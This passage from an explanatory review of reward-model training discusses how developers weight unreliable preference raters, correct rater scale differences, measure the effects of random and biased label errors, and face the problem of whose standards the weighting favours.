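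One label also says little about whether it is wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a developer who knows the true scores of both responses and thinks that a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed. Even the best possible guess about which it is will be wrong with probability

1 / (1 + exp(|r(A) − r(B)|))

That is 27% when the scores differ by one point and 5% when they differ by three. A rater's test score helps because it adds evidence from other items. The developer can use the score in the reward model's training loss in at least three ways.

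The simplest way to weight raters is to multiply each label's loss by a weight for the rater who gave it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes this, with a weight based on the rater's consistency. The weights have to be set outside the reward model's training, because training that could also adjust them could reduce the loss to zero by setting every weight to zero.

A second way is to give each rater their own steepness, γ, which multiplies the difference r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley–Terry formula. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) do this in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*. This is the noisily rational model from earlier sections, in which even an unreliable rater gets very clear items right.

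The third, Crowd-BT, comes from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. If P₀ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, and h is the chance that a rater reports a preference as it is and not reversed, then

P = h · P₀ + (1 − h) · (1 − P₀)

At h = 0.5, P is one half whatever the scores are, so the rater's labels have no effect. When h is below 0.5, the reward model learns the opposite of what the rater chose. Training can estimate both γ and h from the labels, without a test.

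The three methods differ most in how they treat a label that contradicts the reward model. The figures below show the force with which one label moves the lead, for a rater whom the developer half trusts (a weight of 0.5, γ = 0.5 or h = 0.75):

| Method | Lead of 1, label agrees | Lead of 1, label contradicts | Lead of 5, label agrees | Lead of 5, label contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
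| Multiplier | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| Steepness | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

The multiplier halves the effect of every label on the scores, so wrong labels still change them more than right ones do, by the same ratio. Lowering the steepness for this rater raises the predicted probability that their labels will contradict the reward model, and labels that agree with it widen the gap between the two responses' scores more than they otherwise would. In Crowd-BT, a label that contradicts a large gap has almost no effect, because a slip by the rater is much more likely than an error in the scores.

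Crowd-BT suits raters who sometimes click at random because it is mathematically the same as the coin-flip model of effort, with h = (1 + η)/2. A rater who judges half the items therefore has h = 0.75. On very clear items, the rater's score estimates h. Chen and colleagues suggest using a few gold items to set the starting value of h when a project has many bad raters.

Crowd-BT doesn't work well for biased raters. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* that it treats someone who favours, say, the left-hand response as a random clicker and loses whatever information their labels contain. Their alternative estimates how often each rater answers based on the content and how often based on irrelevant features, such as screen position. Position is irrelevant to quality, but a developer would find it harder to decide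 whether a preference for longer responses is a bias or a legitimate taste.

All these methods also give each rater a single number across all subjects, but describing a rater who knows cooking but not chemistry takes at least two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes this limitation for the steepness model.

### Correcting a rater's scale

Raters can also differ in how they use a rating scale. One may give most responses between 70 and 90 out of 100, and another between 20 and 60, without either being more accurate. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after the reward model has been trained. For each rater, the method fits a straight line from the reward model's score r to the rating that person would give:

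rating = α · r + β

The slope α describes how widely the rater spreads scores, and the offset β describes how generous the rater is. Many raters provide too few ratings to fit a line reliably, so the method shrinks each slope and offset towards the average, using the same formula for ω as above.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 people from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. The method reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3, a cut of 8.58%, compared with using one shared line for all raters. Separate lines without shrinkage cut the error by 7.02%. Lines with shrinkage predicted better than the shared line once a rater had given five ratings, whereas lines without it needed 20 ratings to match the shared line. Most of the gain came from the offset, which alone cut the error by 7.46%.

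The reward model's accuracy at predicting which of two responses a rater preferred stayed at exactly 68.34%. It could not have changed, because a rising straight line never alters the order of two scores. Suppose the reward model gives two responses 2 and 1. A strict rater's line might turn these into 45 and 30, and a generous rater's into 85 and 80, but the first response stays ahead in both cases. (One rater's line sloped slightly downward, which did not affect the measured accuracy.)

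Correcting a rater's scale is different from weighting the rater by competence. If a strict rater scores every response lower by the same amount, that amount cancels out when the developer compares two of the rater's scores, so strictness is no reason to give the rater's preferences less weight. A competence weight changes how much each rater's choices count, which can change which response is preferred overall. *ResponseRank* avoids differences in scale by ranking signals of preference strength, like response times, only within groups of similar labels, such as those from one rater.

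Raj also relabelled preference pairs with the corrected scores and trained new AI models on them. Accuracy on unseen people's preferences rose by 12.9 points for one model and 8.8 for another. Correcting the scale may not have caused these gains. If each pair was relabelled for a single rater, the uncorrected scores would have produced the same order, and the gains may instead have come from replacing noisy human labels with the reward model's predictions.

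*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares the two problems more directly, by adding errors to a reward model's training labels. The model started with an accuracy of 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. When the researchers shifted the rating scale by various amounts, its accuracy ranged from 0.808 to 0.846. It fell to 0.804 when they made 25% of the labels random, and to 0.757 when they made 50% random. They conclude that shifts do no meaningful harm, though the worst result for a shift was almost as low as the result for 25% random labels.

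### What label errors and filters do to trained models

The random-label results suggest that removing careless raters would help modestly. With half the labels random, the reward model lost less than nine points. If the loss is roughly proportional to the share of random labels, a developer whose labels are 20% random could gain about three points by removing the random ones. This is close to the 3.2-point improvement that *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports from giving the same raters better tools, although the two figures come from different models and tests.

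Reversed labels do more damage than random ones. Luo and colleagues reversed some labels at random and then trained AI models by direct preference optimization. Against a model trained on the original labels, the model with 10% of labels reversed won 45.9% of comparisons, and the one with 30% reversed won 34.5%. Their own method lets the model being trained discount or reverse labels that strongly contradict it. The win rate of models trained this way did not fall as they reversed more labels.

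Errors that follow a pattern do much more damage than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a small language model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with some of the labels reversed. Reversing 40% at random reduced the model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 63.3% to 57.0%. Reversing only 10%, in a way that favoured shorter responses, reduced it to 51.7%, barely better than chance. Once this kind of error reached 20%, a method designed to resist noisy labels did worse than ordinary training. Developers may therefore benefit more from finding a few raters who share a bias than from finding many who click at random.

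Checking labels one by one is a weak way to find bad ones. The same researchers' method gives less weight to pairs on which small changes to the AI have a large effect. In a test with 20% of labels reversed at random, reversed labels made up 30.1% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 16.9% of the fifth with the highest, so most of the labels that the method discounted had not been reversed.

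The most relevant recent experiment on weighting raters is by Huang and colleagues. Their method gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters, it raised one AI model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%. The Arena-Hard result improved in ten of the 12 combinations of two datasets, two AI models and three training methods.

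It is doubtful that identifying good raters caused the improvement. The method classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under an ordinary vote, so it also trained on cleaner pairs. Simply dropping the pairs that raters said they were least confident about raised the win rate to 45.2%, about half of the full gain. Weighting pairs by agreement without estimating reliability lowered it to 42.5%. The second dataset did not identify its raters, so the researchers treated all the first labels as one rater's, all the second labels as another's, and so on. The method improved results there too, even though each of these six "raters" may have been several people.

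Most raters with extremely low reliability scores had labelled very few items, so their scores were unstable, like those from short tests, and shrinkage would have helped. The scores were also based on agreement between raters rather than on a test. No published experiment appears to have weighted preference raters by test score and measured the resulting reward model. The closest evidence from ordinary crowdsourcing is mixed, since Wullschleger and colleagues found that better estimates of workers' ability did not reliably produce better classifiers.

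### Whose standard the weights favour

Weighting by a test score can also do harm when the test contains contested items. Suppose 70% of careful raters put warmth first and 30% put accuracy first, as in the earlier example, where the two kinds of rater scored 90% and 60% with a key that favoured warmth, and the reverse with one that favoured accuracy. The developer then multiplies each rater's loss by the log-odds weight for that score. On a new item that trades accuracy against warmth, the reward model would learn these preferences:

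| Treatment of the labels | Weighted share for the warmer response | Fitted lead of the warmer response |
|---|---|---|
| All labels count equally | 70% | 0.85 |
| All count equally, but 30% of them are random | 64% | 0.58 |
| Weighted by a test that favours warmth | 93% | 2.54 |
| Weighted by a test that favours accuracy | 30% | −0.84 |

Careless labels cut the warmer response's lead by about a third but leave it ahead. The test that favours warmth triples the lead, and the test that favours accuracy reverses it, even though seven in ten careful raters prefer the warmer response. With the accuracy test, shrinking the scores as for a 20-item test would leave the two responses almost tied. A pass mark of 80% would be more extreme than any weight, because it would keep only the raters who shared the test-setter's standard.

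Methods that learn from the labels themselves have a similar problem. Crowd-BT would reverse the labels of a rater who usually disagreed with everyone else. A method that corrects individual labels can't distinguish a mistake from a minority opinion that the reward model hasn't learned.

Whether this matters depends on what the raters are for. A developer who wants them to reproduce its own judgment would want the weights to have this effect. Anthropic's early researchers had a different aim, which Coyne classes as the evidence role. They let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI, and banned only a few for very poor work. A developer with that aim could base weights only on clear items, which measure effort, so that both kinds of careful rater would count equally and random clickers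 would count for less.

Even with fair weights, a single reward model may be unable to represent everyone. For example, raters might fall into three equally large groups. The first ranks three responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the best a reward model can do is score all three equally, which would hide that every rater has a clear ranking. Giving one group more than half of the total weight would produce a consistent order only by adopting that group's ranking.

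Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that a more capable reward model doesn't solve this, because a model that distinguishes more differences between responses loses less information but also uncovers more of these cycles. In their experiments on joke ratings, sushi ratings and chatbot comparisons, the total error was often lowest for a model of intermediate detail.

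Separate reward models for each group would avoid the conflict, since each group's ranking is consistent, but they need more data. If a developer split the warmth and accuracy raters, the smaller group would have 30% of the labels, so its standard errors would be almost twice those from the full dataset. The developer would also have to identify the groups and decide which reward model to use for each user. Demographics may not be enough to identify the groups. Raj found that age, education, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the variation in how PRISM raters used the scale, though they may explain more of what people prefer.

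A compromise is to train a shared reward model and add an adjustment for each group, shrunk towards zero when the group has few labels. This uses the data more efficiently, but it pulls the smallest groups furthest towards the majority. Raj found the same problem with individual raters, where shrinkage improved predictions for 71.9% of them and worsened predictions for 28.1%. Raj recommends a separate check of how shrinkage affects minority raters when their unusual views matter to the decision.
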